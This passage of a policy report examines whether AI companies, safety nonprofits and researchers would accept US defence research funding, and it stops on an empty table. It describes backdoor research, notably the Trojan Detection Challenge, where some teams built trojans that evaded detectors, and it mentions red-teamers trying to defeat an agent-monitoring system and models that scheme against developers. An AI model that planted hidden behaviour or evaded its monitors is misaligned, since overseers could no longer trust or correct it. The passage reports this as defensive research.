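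Civilian agencies reacted similarly at first. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear stockpile, paused work that used Anthropic's models and issued stop-work orders to the company. The agency and Anthropic had earlier developed a filter that identifies dangerous questions about nuclear weapons, so the orders may have interrupted safety research as well as sales. Judge Lin ruled against the Department of Energy, the agency's parent, on this point.

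### Why a company might accept or refuse research funding

Money is a weak reason for a frontier company to apply. AI Forge capped its first awards at $1.5 million, less than 1 percent of the ceiling on each company's 2025 agreement. Anthropic told Judge Lin that the full set of government measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and one AI Forge award would be less than a tenth of 1 percent of even $2 billion. Interpretability researchers are also scarce, and they are more useful to a company working on its own models than on a government milestone.

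The other benefits are more persuasive. An agency can give a company's researchers access to classified problems and to evidence about foreign attackers that they could not get elsewhere. A company that helps design a test for AI systems can try to give its own models a fair chance of passing, which matters because the test may later become a condition of sale. Safety work for the government also supports a company's claim to be responsible, which helps with customers, regulators and recruits.

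Anthropic's conduct in April 2026 fits this account. While it was suing the government, it briefed officials on its new model, Mythos, gave government partners access, and committed substantial resources to securing critical software at no cost to national security customers. Amodei discussed further collaboration with senior White House officials on April 17. By then the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying the model, according to news reports cited by Judge Lin. Anthropic had a clear motive to repair the relationship and strengthen its position in court, so its conduct is poor evidence of what a company would do without such a dispute. But it shows that a frontier company will do unpaid security work for the government when it values the access and goodwill.

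A company that cooperates without payment also avoids the data-rights clauses and milestones that come with an award, and AI Forge's open licensing lets it use the results without having bid. It therefore makes sense for most companies to advise, supply credits and read the papers. An agency that wants more would have to offer something companies cannot get by advising, such as classified data for a joint project.

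The dispute has added a political risk. Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* quotes a source in the contracting industry who said in April that firms feared punishment for past decisions or public positions. A company that joins a research programme gives the government another relationship to cut off over an unrelated disagreement. This should worry a company with strict limits on military use more than one that has already accepted any lawful use. The companies most likely to stay away, or to be kept away, are therefore those that disagree with the Pentagon about safety.

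The risk should not be exaggerated, because OpenAI, Google and xAI have shown no sign of leaving defence work, and some of them have probably gained business from Anthropic's exclusion. Michael has said that the Pentagon will "never again" depend on a single AI supplier, which gives it a reason to keep several companies content. The "any lawful use" question is also less pressing for a research award than for a sale. Hegseth's January order covers contracts through which the Pentagon buys AI services, and a company that studies its own model and delivers only a tool and a report is not obviously selling such a service. But the company's lawyers, and the staff who have signed open letters about military work, would want written confirmation that the order does not apply.

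## Whether AI safety nonprofits would bid

A $1 million DARPA award would be negligible to a frontier company but substantial for a safety nonprofit with 20 or 30 staff. Several of these nonprofits already work for governments, though nearly all of that work is for civilian bodies, mostly in Europe.

### Government work so far

The European Union provides the best evidence of whether these groups will bid for public contracts. In 2025 the European Commission's AI Office, which helps enforce the EU's AI Act, invited bids for €9.08 million of technical work on testing large models. SamuelK (2025), in *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, complained that safety groups were not applying. SamuelK worked for a firm that supports bidders and had seen such contracts go to the same consultants, who knew the paperwork but little about AI. SamuelK advised groups with fewer than 15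 staff to find a partner and all bidders to show at least one significant past project.

About half a year later, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, won part of that work. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), it leads a three-year project on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks with SecureBio and SaferAI, and with three other organisations as subcontractors. Nonprofits can evidently get through the unfamiliar paperwork.

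Influence over how regulators test models is a likelier motive for the bid than money. SecureBio, for example, will fit its existing test of AI systems' virology skills into the Commission's assessment framework. SecureBio (2026) calls this its second major government contract for such tests, after one from CAISI in the United States. The Commission had valued the part of the tender covered by the bid at €1.8 million, or about €600,000 a year shared among six organisations, whereas FAR.AI had raised more than $30 million in funding commitments during 2025.

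Other groups have similar clients. METR lists Britain's AI Security Institute among its funders and advises the EU's AI Office on the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for inspecting models, also works for the AI Office. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, does too, according to its *Funders* page. Redwood Research wrote a paper with the British institute on how a developer could argue that its safeguards would contain a hostile model, but Redwood's home page doesn't mention payment.

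Defence money is much rarer. The clearest case is the Topos Institute, a mathematical research nonprofit that is only on the edge of AI safety. Its *Supporters* page lists grants from DARPA and the Air Force's research office, and money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a regular donor to AI safety groups. EleutherAI, which trains and studies open models, has received a civilian award of supercomputer time from the Department of Energy, according to the database LittleSis. Its head, Stella Biderman, has worked for the defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton.

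The table shows this record alongside the groups' private funding. The figure for the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, comes from Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, which draws on tax filings. The figure for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment groups, comes from MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

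| Group | Government work | Defence or intelligence money | Private funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | British funding, EU contract | None on record | Many foundations and individuals |
| FAR.AI | EU contract | None on record | Over $30 million committed in 2025 |
| Transluce | EU contract | None on record | Sought $11 million for one year |
| Epoch AI | EU and British contracts | None on record | $22.7 million grant in October 2026 |
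| Redwood Research | Joint paper with British institute | None on record | No funders on its home page |
| MIRI | None on record | None on record | $16.3 million since December 2025 |
| CAIS | None on record | None on record | $13.0 million in 2023 and 2024 |
| EleutherAI | US supercomputer time | None on record | Open Philanthropy, amount not listed |
| Topos Institute | NSF and British grants | DARPA and Air Force grants | Amounts not listed |

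A group that worked under a university or a contractor might not appear in public records, so "none on record" is weaker than "none".

### What the groups' own rules allow

FAR.AI has published the most detailed rules for contract work. According to *We are committed to transparency*, it offers public bodies a discount, sometimes works for them for free, and will sign nondisclosure agreements and give a client ownership of the work. But it keeps the right to publish findings that reveal nothing confidential, and it has turned down contracts that restricted this right. FAR.AI could therefore probably accept an award for fundamental research, but a standard defence contract, which requires official review of each release, looks like the kind of agreement it has refused.

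METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier companies' employees. It does use large amounts of free model access. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, had earlier been willing to accept some employees' donations, so METR seems to have become stricter. Its funding page has no rule against defence money.

Epoch AI judges each potential partner by whether the partner makes important decisions about AI, whether Epoch can publish the results, and whether Epoch will keep editorial control. It makes exceptions on publication for governments that want advice on sensitive subjects. An intelligence agency would easily meet the first criterion but might well fail the other two.

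These groups worry mostly about companies because they study the companies' models. None of the rules above excludes the Pentagon by name, so each group's leaders are free to decide whether to bid for its funding, and outsiders cannot predict their decision from the written policy.

### AE Studio and the argument on LessWrong

AE Studio, a software development company with its own alignment team, is the most active link between DARPA and alignment researchers. Mike Vaiana of AE Studio wrote the LessWrong post that welcomed AI Forge in June 2026, though few of the site's readers could have led a bid for it.

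AE Studio has a commercial interest in government research. It advertises that marketplaces run by DARPA, IARPA and the Pentagon's AI office have rated its research "awardable", a rating that lets agencies fund the work without holding another competition.

Earlier in 2026 it had already tried its own scheme, AICRAFT, a DARPA seedling (a small award to test an idea) that offered six alignment researchers a team of engineers for two weeks each. The researcher would spend about two hours a week explaining the idea and reviewing results, and the engineers would work at least 60 hours. AE Studio chose the winners from 500-word abstracts and could recommend the best projects to DARPA for three more months. The reasoning was that good researchers have more ideas than time, and that the United States has far more machine-learning engineers than alignment specialists.

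This is the lightest arrangement with a defence agency on record for a researcher. The application took under ten minutes, the researcher signed a subcontract with AE Studio instead of dealing with DARPA, and the stipend was $1,000. The scheme could test a nonprofit's idea, but the stipend was too small to pay its staff. AE Studio has since announced another government-funded round of two-week sprints.

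AICRAFT drew sharper criticism than the AI Forge announcement did. Mordechai Rorvig, a science journalist, wrote that a forum for AI safety should not welcome such offers. He considered militaries the worst possible actors for misuse, because they build AI that is dangerous by design. He compared the offer to an oil company recruiting at an environmental conference for help with cleaner drilling. He also objected to the goal of aligning AI with a military's wishes, since such a system could still do terrible things, and he wanted AI with firm moral principles instead.

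One commenter replied that AICRAFT was funded with the Pentagon's basic research money (category 6.1), which supports the same sort of science as an NSF grant, and not with the money DARPA spends on applied work (categories 6.2 and 6.3). Another commenter argued that the Pentagon would build AI systems with or without alignment researchers, and that if they refused to take part, it would rely on whoever remained and get fewer and worse safety methods.

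Participants in basic research would not be designing weapons. That doesn't fully answer Rorvig's objection, because AE Studio had itself promoted the project by arguing that the Pentagon cannot field AI that hides its objectives or behaves unpredictably. The research is attractive to the military because it might make military AI usable.

The second reply depends on how scarce the researchers' help is. Methods developed under AI Forge must have an open licence, and safety groups publish much of their other work too. The Pentagon can therefore use a nonprofit's published monitoring tool without paying for it. This weakens both the claim that a boycott would deprive the military of good methods and the belief that refusing an award keeps one's work out of weapons. The money can, however, change which problems the group studies, and nobody would solve a classified or highly specific military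 problem while working on something else.

Neither reply resolves Rorvig's objection to the goal, because a monitor that holds an agent to its instructions works just as well when the instructions are wrong. Researchers who think the main danger is AI escaping human control will see such a monitor as progress, but those who think the main danger is the people giving the orders may not.

### What a defence award could add, and what it could cost

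AE Studio presented AICRAFT as a step towards government investment on a scale that grants and private philanthropy could not match. Current awards are not on that scale. Even ten AI Forge awards at the first-cycle cap would total less than one donor gave Epoch AI in October 2026.

Contact with military users is harder to buy with private money. A nonprofit studying how officers rely on an AI agent under pressure has to work with officers. CAIS has moved furthest in this direction. In June 2026 it founded the Frontier Security Institute in Washington to supply research and analysis to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and Congress. It put a former destroyer captain in charge and hired a former acting commerce secretary as chief operating officer (CAIS, 2026). The institute's early subjects include how to secure advanced models and how military operators test them.

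CAIS has found a way to reach these officials without winning a research award. This approach could conflict with seeking an award, because DARPA bars its technical advisers from doing research for it.

Influence over standards is probably the strongest reason to bid. The consultants in SamuelK's complaint would otherwise have written tests that regulators use. In defence, a contractor may likewise design the Pentagon's test for deceptive behaviour if no specialist in the subject takes part. But AI Forge gives nonprofits little of this influence, since they cannot lead projects and have no seat on its advisory boards.

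Access to models is a weaker incentive for safety nonprofits than DARPA might expect. AI Forge offers credits, which help a university group, but METR already gets free model access from several frontier companies. METR and Redwood Research have also had closer access than AI Forge has promised anyone. In 2026, one employee from each spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents.

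The main risk for these groups is losing their independence. METR considers independent funding crucial to choosing promising research and reporting accurately. A Pentagon award would create a new conflict of interest, because the Pentagon buys models from the companies that METR assesses and has fought one of them in court. Readers might reasonably question the impartiality of a METR report on Anthropic or one of its competitors if it were published while the Pentagon was funding METR. The funding from the British institute and the EU raises a milder version of this problem, since neither buys models for a military.

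A nonprofit can limit this risk by capping its defence income. FAR.AI limits revenue from for-profit AI developers to 10 percent of its total. It has no equivalent limit for government funding, but a group worried about depending on one agency could easily adopt a similar cap.

Secrecy would probably harm these nonprofits more than it would harm a contractor. They persuade companies and officials by publishing, so a finding they cannot release is of little use to them. Fundamental research avoids this problem, as does an unclassified subaward under a cleared contractor.

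Staffing problems are harder to solve by choosing the right agreement. FAR.AI's employment policy forbids discrimination by nationality, citizenship or immigration status. Even under AI Forge, which lets researchers on work visas take part but not lead, FAR.AI's managers would have to treat staff differently based on immigration status. A civilian award without these conditions avoids the problem.

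### Whether an award would repay the cost of applying

The cost of bidding depends on whether a group leads a proposal or joins one. If a nonprofit spends $300,000 a year on each researcher, a full proposal that takes one researcher three months costs $75,000. If it wins one bid in five, it would spend $375,000 on proposals for each award. A half-time administrator at $75,000 a year would add $150,000 over two years. After these costs, a $2 million award, CLARA's maximum, would leave about $1.5 million.

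Joining a university's bid is much cheaper than leading one, and the university handles most of the paperwork. If the nonprofit contributes one week of a researcher's time to each proposal, five attempts cost about $29,000, which a $300,000 share of an AI Forge project would easily cover. These figures are assumptions, and the result depends most on the success rate. If one proposal in 20 won, the lead bidder would spend $1.5 million on proposals and have about $350,000 left for research after paying the administrator.

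So a federal award can repay the cost of applying if the nonprofit already wanted to do the research. If it would rather work on something else, the remaining $1.5 million is partly a payment for changing its plans. Private grants often don't require such a change. Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave Epoch AI $22.7 million in general support in October 2026, as much as 11 awards at CLARA's cap. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes funding commitments meant to help FAR.AI grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year.

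The clearest weakness of private funding is dependence on one donor. Coefficient Giving accounts for about 96 percent of the donations to Epoch AI whose amounts are public. Much of the foundation's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook, who also gave MIRI $10 million early in 2026. Good Ventures, the foundation he set up with his wife, supplied $9.2 million of the $13.0 million in CAIS funding that Grantable identified. If the couple changed their minds, many of the groups would be hurt at once, and a government award would be a useful hedge against that.

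Donations are also erratic. MIRI set out to raise $6 million in December 2025 and brought in $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching funds. About 71 percent of the direct donations arrived on or after December 25. Two donors then gave $12.9 million within weeks, and MIRI roughly tripled its reserves. Barnes has said that fundraising somewhat limits hiring at METR, a larger group, because AI companies' salaries have risen so steeply. An award capped at $1.5 million for a whole team would do little to help such groups match those salaries.

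Some groups are turning to customers instead. At the time of its appeal for donations, Transluce earned about 20 percent of its funding, and it hopes to build that income into a sustainable business. Apollo Research, known for its work on models that scheme against their developers, left its nonprofit sponsor in January 2026 and became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. It expected demand for its research to outgrow what a nonprofit could supply, and raised money from investors to build tools for monitoring AI agents (Apollo Research, 2026). It could sell such a tool to the Pentagon without joining a research programme.

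Civilian governments are another alternative. UK AISI's Alignment Project awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, with grants of up to £1 million. Britain has also hired nonprofits directly. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records a £5 million contract with Rethink Priorities UK, and its *Justification* (2025) records one with SaferAI worth about £64,000.

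With these alternatives, few established groups have a financial reason to lead a defence bid. FAR.AI is a plausible partner on an unclassified university project, because it has won a government contract and its rules permit the work. METR would have more reason to hesitate, because it judges the companies' models. Smaller or newer groups without a large donor are the most likely to need the money, but they are also the least able to afford failed proposals.

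### Contributing without an award

Safety researchers have also advanced a defence agency's research problem through a contest outside its programme. In 2022, while TrojAI was running, Mazeika, Hendrycks (who now runs CAIS) and colleagues invited researchers to find hidden behaviour, known as trojans, in neural networks. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (2023) describes the contest. The organisers credited TrojAI with pushing the field forward, but noted that detectors were scoring above 90 percent on standard trojans and that few people had studied trojans designed to evade detection.

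The contest had two rounds. In the first, some teams built detectors to tell clean networks from sabotaged ones. Others were given networks they knew to be sabotaged, and tried to identify the wrong answer the attacker had planted or the part of an image that triggered it. In a separate track, teams tried to plant trojans that the organisers' detectors would miss. In the final round, teams tried to detect new networks that the organisers had sabotaged using a leading evasion method.

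The table compares the winners with the best of the organisers' baseline methods. A detection score is the percentage chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen sabotaged network as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 50 is no better than guessing.

| Task | Best baseline | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Detect sabotaged networks | 73.7 | 99.98 |
| Identify the planted answer (percent correct) | 55.7 | 98.6 |
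| Locate the trigger (percent overlap) | 6.6 | 28.4 |
| Evade detectors (lower is better) | 73.9 | 49.3 |
| Detect the evasive trojans, final round | 60.3 | 100.0 |

The organisers' detectors did no better than guessing against the winning evasion entry, but new detectors caught the evasive trojans in the final round perfectly. Locating the trigger remained difficult. For an agency, this is evidence that passing a current detector is a poor guarantee against future attackers, and that a better detector may already be within reach.

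IARPA's own researchers could benefit directly. The PurdueRutgers team came second in two tracks, and an Indiana University team tied for first in the final. Purdue and Indiana were partners in TrojAI. The organisers built about 8,000 networks for the contest, totalling just over 60 gigabytes. To stop richer teams from buying an advantage, they banned entrants in the detection and analysis tracks from training extra sabotaged networks and checked the winners' code.

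The contest was cheap partly because it used small image classifiers and no language models. Running the same contest with current AI agents would cost far more, and a nonprofit would have to raise that money itself. But it could choose the question, hire whomever it wanted and publish everything. University teams with AI Forge money could enter alongside everyone else. METR or Redwood Research could, for instance, publish a set of agents with planted misbehaviour and invite people to test their monitors on them.

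## What AI researchers say about military work in surveys and open letters

An organisation that can accept defence money may still employ people who refuse to work on the project it funds. Surveys and open letters give some idea of how common such refusals would be, but nobody appears to have surveyed alignment researchers about defence funding. The best figures cover AI professionals and machine-learning researchers in general, and most predate ChatGPT.

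### Surveys from 2019 and 2020

In autumn 2019 Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. The survey covered their views on researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons (systems that select and attack targets by themselves), surveillance and military logistics. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed work on the weapons but were less opposed to other military applications, particularly logistics software. They had little trust in national militaries to develop AI in the public interest.

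These answers measure approval of what the profession does, but someone may approve of researchers writing logistics software for the army without wanting to write it themselves.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation at Georgetown University, surveyed people with AI skills at American AI companies for *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020). It emailed about 4,000 people between March and May 2020, and 160 replied. The main question asked whether they generally felt "negative, neutral, or positive" about working on an AI project funded by the Defense Department. CSET reported that 38 percent were positive, nearly 40 percent were neutral and less than a quarter were negative, including 7 percent who were extremely negative.

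More than three-quarters of respondents did not object to defence work, but fewer than four in ten welcomed it, so the result can be made to look more or less favourable depending on how the neutral group is counted. The 4 percent response rate is a bigger problem, since people with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. CSET tried an invitation that left out national security, and the response rate hardly changed, which is mildly reassuring. The respondents also resembled the wider group in employer size and location, but nobody knows whether they shared its opinions of the military.

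### How answers change with the kind of work

Aiken and colleagues also ran an experiment in which each respondent read about one of five Defense Department projects, imagined that their employer was considering a bid, and rated their willingness to work on it. Overall, 64 percent were willing, but willingness varied greatly by project.

Between December 2020 and April 2021, RAND ran a larger survey that asked 1,178 software engineers a related question about how comfortable they were with various military uses of AI. The table combines results from both surveys.

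| Kind of work | Answer | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting extreme weather for US disaster relief | 86% willing (18 of 21 people) | CSET |
| Predicting extreme weather for relief efforts with US allies | 81% willing (21 of 26) | CSET |
| Augmented-reality headsets for US soldiers in combat | 42% willing (8 of 19) | CSET |
| AI that uses lethal force without human supervision | 71% uncomfortable | RAND |

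The groups in CSET's experiment were very small, so the exact percentages mean little, but the gap between humanitarian and battlefield projects was statistically significant. The battlefield project, a headset, was also fairly mild because it would not choose targets. CSET did not ask about autonomous weapons in this experiment, so the results are not evidence of support for them.

RAND's respondents accepted some uses of force. According to CSET, which later compared the two surveys, they were "overwhelmingly comfortable" with a group of protective and non-battlefield uses of AI, including auditing financial transactions, managing supply chains and forcibly intercepting unmanned weapons. The purpose of the force and whether a human is in charge seem to matter more than whether the project is military.

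A majority of CSET's respondents said they would be more willing to take part if the money were for basic research only. Just over 40 percent said the same if it were for defensive applications, and a similar share if the Pentagon made a stronger commitment to safety. AI Forge, which DARPA calls fundamental research and which requires open licences, comes closer to meeting these conditions than a combat project would. But neither survey described a project to make military AI more reliable.

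One of CSET's respondents gave "DOD stakeholders who don’t understand the potential and limits of AI" as a reason to refuse military work, though an alignment researcher might consider that a reason to take part.

### How answers change with who is asked

RAND surveyed engineers at defence contractors, engineers at Silicon Valley companies and graduates of leading computer science departments. According to ExecutiveGov, the survey found no unbridgeable gap between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley. More than two-thirds of each group considered cyberattacks a critical threat to the United States. But at least a third of respondents at three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. An agency recruiting from such companies for a weapons project should therefore expect some refusals.

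About half of CSET's respondents had worked for an employer with Pentagon contracts, and they were more positive about defence work than the others, especially if they had worked on the funded project themselves. This could be because the experience improved their opinion, or because people who dislike the military avoid such employers. Some respondents did say that concerns about the Pentagon had affected where they chose to work.

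Views also varied by agency. Of the five agencies that CSET asked about, respondents rated the NSF and NIST most highly, and a majority also viewed DARPA favourably. Opinions of the National Security Agency were slightly unfavourable on balance. These results are encouraging for AI Forge but less so for IARPA, which is also an intelligence body. However, only 67 people answered this question, six years before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

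AI professionals also trust the military less than the public does. In a 2018 survey, Americans trusted the US military to develop AI more than any other group they were asked about except university researchers. CSET's respondents ranked it below universities, their own employers, the European Union and American technology companies. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public opinion in nine countries, compares support for military uses of AI that differ in purpose and in how much control humans keep. It examines whether concerns about autonomous weapons extend to other military AI, or whether attitudes follow general beliefs about AI's benefits and risks.

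### Newer surveys

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent survey, a global one. It analysed 4,260 responses from people who had posted AI papers online, a response rate of 7.6 percent. The survey ran in June and July 2024, so even it predates the Pentagon's agreements with the frontier companies. About three-quarters of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations, so they resemble AI Forge's applicants more than CSET's sample did. Only a quarter of those who named a country worked in the United States.

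One question was how government funding for AI should change in different areas. Respondents were much less enthusiastic about funding military AI than AI for healthcare and education. This is weak evidence on who would take defence money, because a professor could want the government to spend less on military AI and still accept a DARPA award for interpretability, particularly if other funding were scarce.

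Two other results help explain the reluctance. When asked for their biggest worry about AI, 10.6 percent of respondents gave answers that fell under malicious use, the most common category. One of them listed "armed forces" alongside criminals and profit-hungry companies. Two-thirds of all respondents also agreed that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the effects of those systems. Researchers who believe this will find it hard to disclaim responsibility for how a military customer uses their tool.

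By contrast, only 4 percent named alignment and control as their main worry, and 3.4 percent named existential risk. Alignment researchers are therefore a small and unusual part of the field, so the general results may not apply to them.

Surveys of alignment researchers have mostly asked about topics other than military work. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes their views on research agendas and reports that they generally do not think the field is on track to solve alignment. That pessimism could be a reason to welcome any new funder, but this is a guess. CaML's *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* asked a panel of 14 researchers and the public to vote on contested statements. Commenters discussed whether tests of AI systems will become useless, whether the systems can suffer, and whether the field neglects the danger of extreme concentrations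 of power. The last concern is close to Rorvig's worry about who gives the orders.

### The Project Maven letter

Employees have also taken positions during real disputes, beginning with Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to develop software that detects and classifies objects in images. Google received an 18-month contract for the project. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees told the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in a signed letter that "Google should not be in the business of war." Several people resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to support the use of AI in weapons, but it has since dropped that promise.

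Microsoft employees protested their company's bid for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract that same year, but Microsoft stayed in the competition and won. The two cases suggest that an employee letter can end a project, but not reliably.

The Maven signatories objected to the Pentagon as a customer and to the work it does. Taken literally, their demand would rule out Pentagon contracts for logistics or testing as well as weapons, though some signatories may have objected only to the Maven contract.

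### The 2026 letters

The main letter of 2026, "We Will Not Be Divided", made a much narrower demand. Employees of Google and OpenAI asked their leaders to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for "autonomously killing people without human oversight". Anthropic had refused to give up the same two limits.

Published counts of the signatures differ because the number rose quickly. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 on February 27. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reported over 450, about half of them by name and almost 400 from Google. On February 28, a blog, Mr Branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026), listed 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI, all described as confirmed current employees. The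 blog is a weak source, but its split between the companies is close to Engadget's. Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900 by March 10, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported almost a thousand.

There were several other protests:

- **Google's AI staff.** More than 100 of them wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same two limits on its Gemini models, according to The Decoder. Dean had already expressed support for Anthropic's position.
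- **Workers across the industry.** HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use* describes letters from workers and organisers at Google, Amazon, Microsoft and other companies. They asked employers to limit or reject contracts that would allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and criticised the Pentagon for labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk.
- **The court case.** Employees of Google and OpenAI filed a brief supporting Anthropic, a direct competitor, and signed it in a personal capacity.
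- **A resignation.** Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left over the controversy.

Fortune (2026), citing an anonymous researcher at Google DeepMind, reported that a letter to Google's management against military uses of its technology had about a thousand signatures in May. Some people may have signed more than one letter, so adding these totals together could count them more than once.

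A thousand signatures is a small share of Google's workforce of well over 100,000, but that doesn't show that everyone else approves. One of Fortune's sources said that after Maven, Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. Signing also carries a risk, as the number of anonymous signatories suggests. In CSET's experiment, people who disliked a project mostly said they would avoid working on it or raise concerns with a superior, and few said they would protest publicly or resign. Someone who would turn down a defence grant may therefore never sign an open letter.

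Most of the letters were also open to any employee, so the totals do not show how many signatories were researchers, let alone safety researchers. The exception is the letter to Dean, which came from AI staff. A person could consistently sign "We Will Not Be Divided" and accept DARPA money for interpretability research, because the signatories asked for limits on two uses, and research that makes models easier to understand and control arguably supports those limits.

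### From opinions to a particular award

CSET argues that its question about willingness measures behaviour, whereas RAND's question about comfort measures only attitudes. The distinction is useful but slightly overstated, because CSET's respondents were predicting what they would do about a hypothetical project. They gave up nothing by answering yes and had no contract to consider.

In CSET's survey, people who were positive about defence work were more likely than its critics to worry about clearance rules and underfunded projects. The critics overwhelmingly cited discomfort with how the Pentagon would use the results. An agency can therefore recruit some of the willing researchers by offering better terms, but the critics would need a different kind of project. Among the critics, 45 percent said they would be more willing if the work had administrative or other non-combat uses, compared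 with 25 percent of the positive group.

When AE Studio advertised *AICRAFT*, its DARPA-funded scheme for alignment researchers, people asked whether AE Studio, the researcher or the government would own the intellectual property, and what hurdles a researcher would have to clear before publishing. People who ask such questions are already considering the offer, and no opinion survey of alignment researchers has covered these terms.

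The number of eligible people who apply to such a scheme, and the reasons others give for declining, would be much better evidence. AI Forge has 129 participating institutions, but that count is not a substitute, because a university's research office can join without asking whether its professors want the money.

The programmes also need few people. If AI Forge made ten awards a year to teams of eight, it would need 80 researchers, and it could find them even if most of the field refused. The views of the few dozen specialists whose skills are hard to replace matter more to such a programme than general opinion, but they are too few for any of these surveys to measure their views separately.

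## Who becomes a programme manager, and whether AI safety researchers could

An alignment specialist who joined an agency as a programme manager could affect more research than one who won an award from it, because the manager defines the problem that every bidder must address, usually long before anyone knows who will do the work.

### What a manager decides

DARPA's managers help choose and drop teams, and they also "define the challenges and milestones" that structure the research, according to DARPA's *Program Managers*. Built In's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA)* reports that nearly 100 managers oversee about 250 programmes. Dividing DARPA's 2026 budget by 100 gives roughly $43 million a year per manager, nearly 30 times the cap on a first-cycle AI Forge award. This average is crude because the budget also covers overheads.

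The choice of test probably matters most. Suppose a manager wants tools that explain why a language model gave an answer. The table shows three ways to score them.

| What the manager measures | What teams would probably build | How a tool could score well and still fail |
|---|---|---|
| How convincing users find the explanations | Fluent written accounts | The accounts are persuasive but false |
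| How well users predict the model's next answer | Summaries of its typical behaviour | It misses rare, dangerous cases |
| How often the tool finds behaviour that testers planted | Detectors like TrojAI's | It recognises the testers' habits and misses behaviour that arose in ordinary training |

The same university group could enter any of these contests and would do different research in each. A frontier company might produce better entries, but in any given contest it would be working towards the same score as the group.

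Performers still limit what a manager can achieve, because an agency can only fund the proposals it receives. Some managers also have less freedom than others. At AI Forge, which Matthew Marge manages for DARPA, a council of agencies chooses the projects, and frontier companies helped shape the list of problems.

### How the agencies hire managers

According to DARPA's *What is a Program Manager?*, a new manager gets a two-year appointment, which DARPA may extend to four years. The job is in Arlington, Virginia, and managers must be US citizens who can obtain and keep a security clearance, so a permanent resident who could lead an AI Forge project could not manage the programme. IARPA's managers work inside the intelligence community and need a Top Secret clearance with access to specially protected intelligence.

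DARPA can bring in staff outside the ordinary federal hiring process in several ways, and a vacancy notice on USAJOBS, the government's recruitment site, lists three. Section 4092 of title 10 of the US Code lets DARPA appoint scientists and engineers from outside government without the usual competition. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets universities and some other bodies lend staff to federal agencies. The third is a pilot programme for private-sector personnel.

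| | Direct appointment under section 4092 | Loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Scientists and engineers from outside government | Staff of universities, FFRDCs, state and local governments and some nonprofits |
| Who employs the manager | DARPA | The home institution, in most cases |
| Basic pay | Up to about $228,000 in 2026 for most posts | Usually the existing salary, which the agency can reimburse |
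| Length | Four years, with a possible extension of two | Two years, with a possible extension of two |

Under Section 4092, DARPA can also designate up to five posts with basic pay of as much as 150 percent of a cabinet secretary's official salary, or about $380,000. An AI specialist would have to compete with candidates from every other field for one of these posts.

A loan to a federal agency suits a professor, who keeps a university post and often a salary above the federal limit. It might also suit a researcher at a safety nonprofit, but the law covers a nonprofit only if one of its principal functions is providing research, advice or similar services to governments or universities concerned with public management, and an agency must certify that it qualifies. METR, which advises the EU's AI Office, could make a reasonable case. A company cannot lend staff under this law.

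CAISI hires technical staff on ordinary federal pay. NIST (2025) advertised for an AI research scientist at $120,579 to $195,200 a year, and the upper figure was that year's cap on most federal salaries. A separate USAJOBS notice recruited for CAISI's agent security team under direct-hire authority, which agencies can use during a severe shortage of candidates to hire faster but not to pay more.

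### Shares and former employers

A criminal law bars federal officials from taking part in a decision that would directly and predictably affect their own finances, even if the effect is small. The rule also covers the financial interests of a spouse, an organisation that employs the official, and any company with which the official is negotiating a job. An official may own up to $15,000 of a listed company's shares and still handle an award to that company, but unlisted shares are not exempt.

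A second rule is meant to avoid the appearance of bias. For a year after leaving an employer, an official should normally stay out of matters in which that employer is a party, such as its bid for an award, unless the agency gives permission. The period is two years if the employer made an unusual payment of more than $10,000 after learning about the government job.

A programme manager on loan from another employer has a conflict of interest when that employer bids for funding. A Berkeley professor on loan to DARPA is still a Berkeley employee, and could not judge Berkeley's bids. A researcher on loan from a safety nonprofit would face the same restriction, so a group that hoped to win awards might be reluctant to lend a programme manager.

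### A frontier company researcher with unsold shares

Suppose an American has worked on interpretability for four years at a privately held frontier AI company. She owns shares worth $4 million and will receive another $2 million if she stays for two more years. DARPA offers her $220,000 a year to run an interpretability programme that her company might bid on, advise or supply with models.

| Interest | Likely result |
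|---|---|
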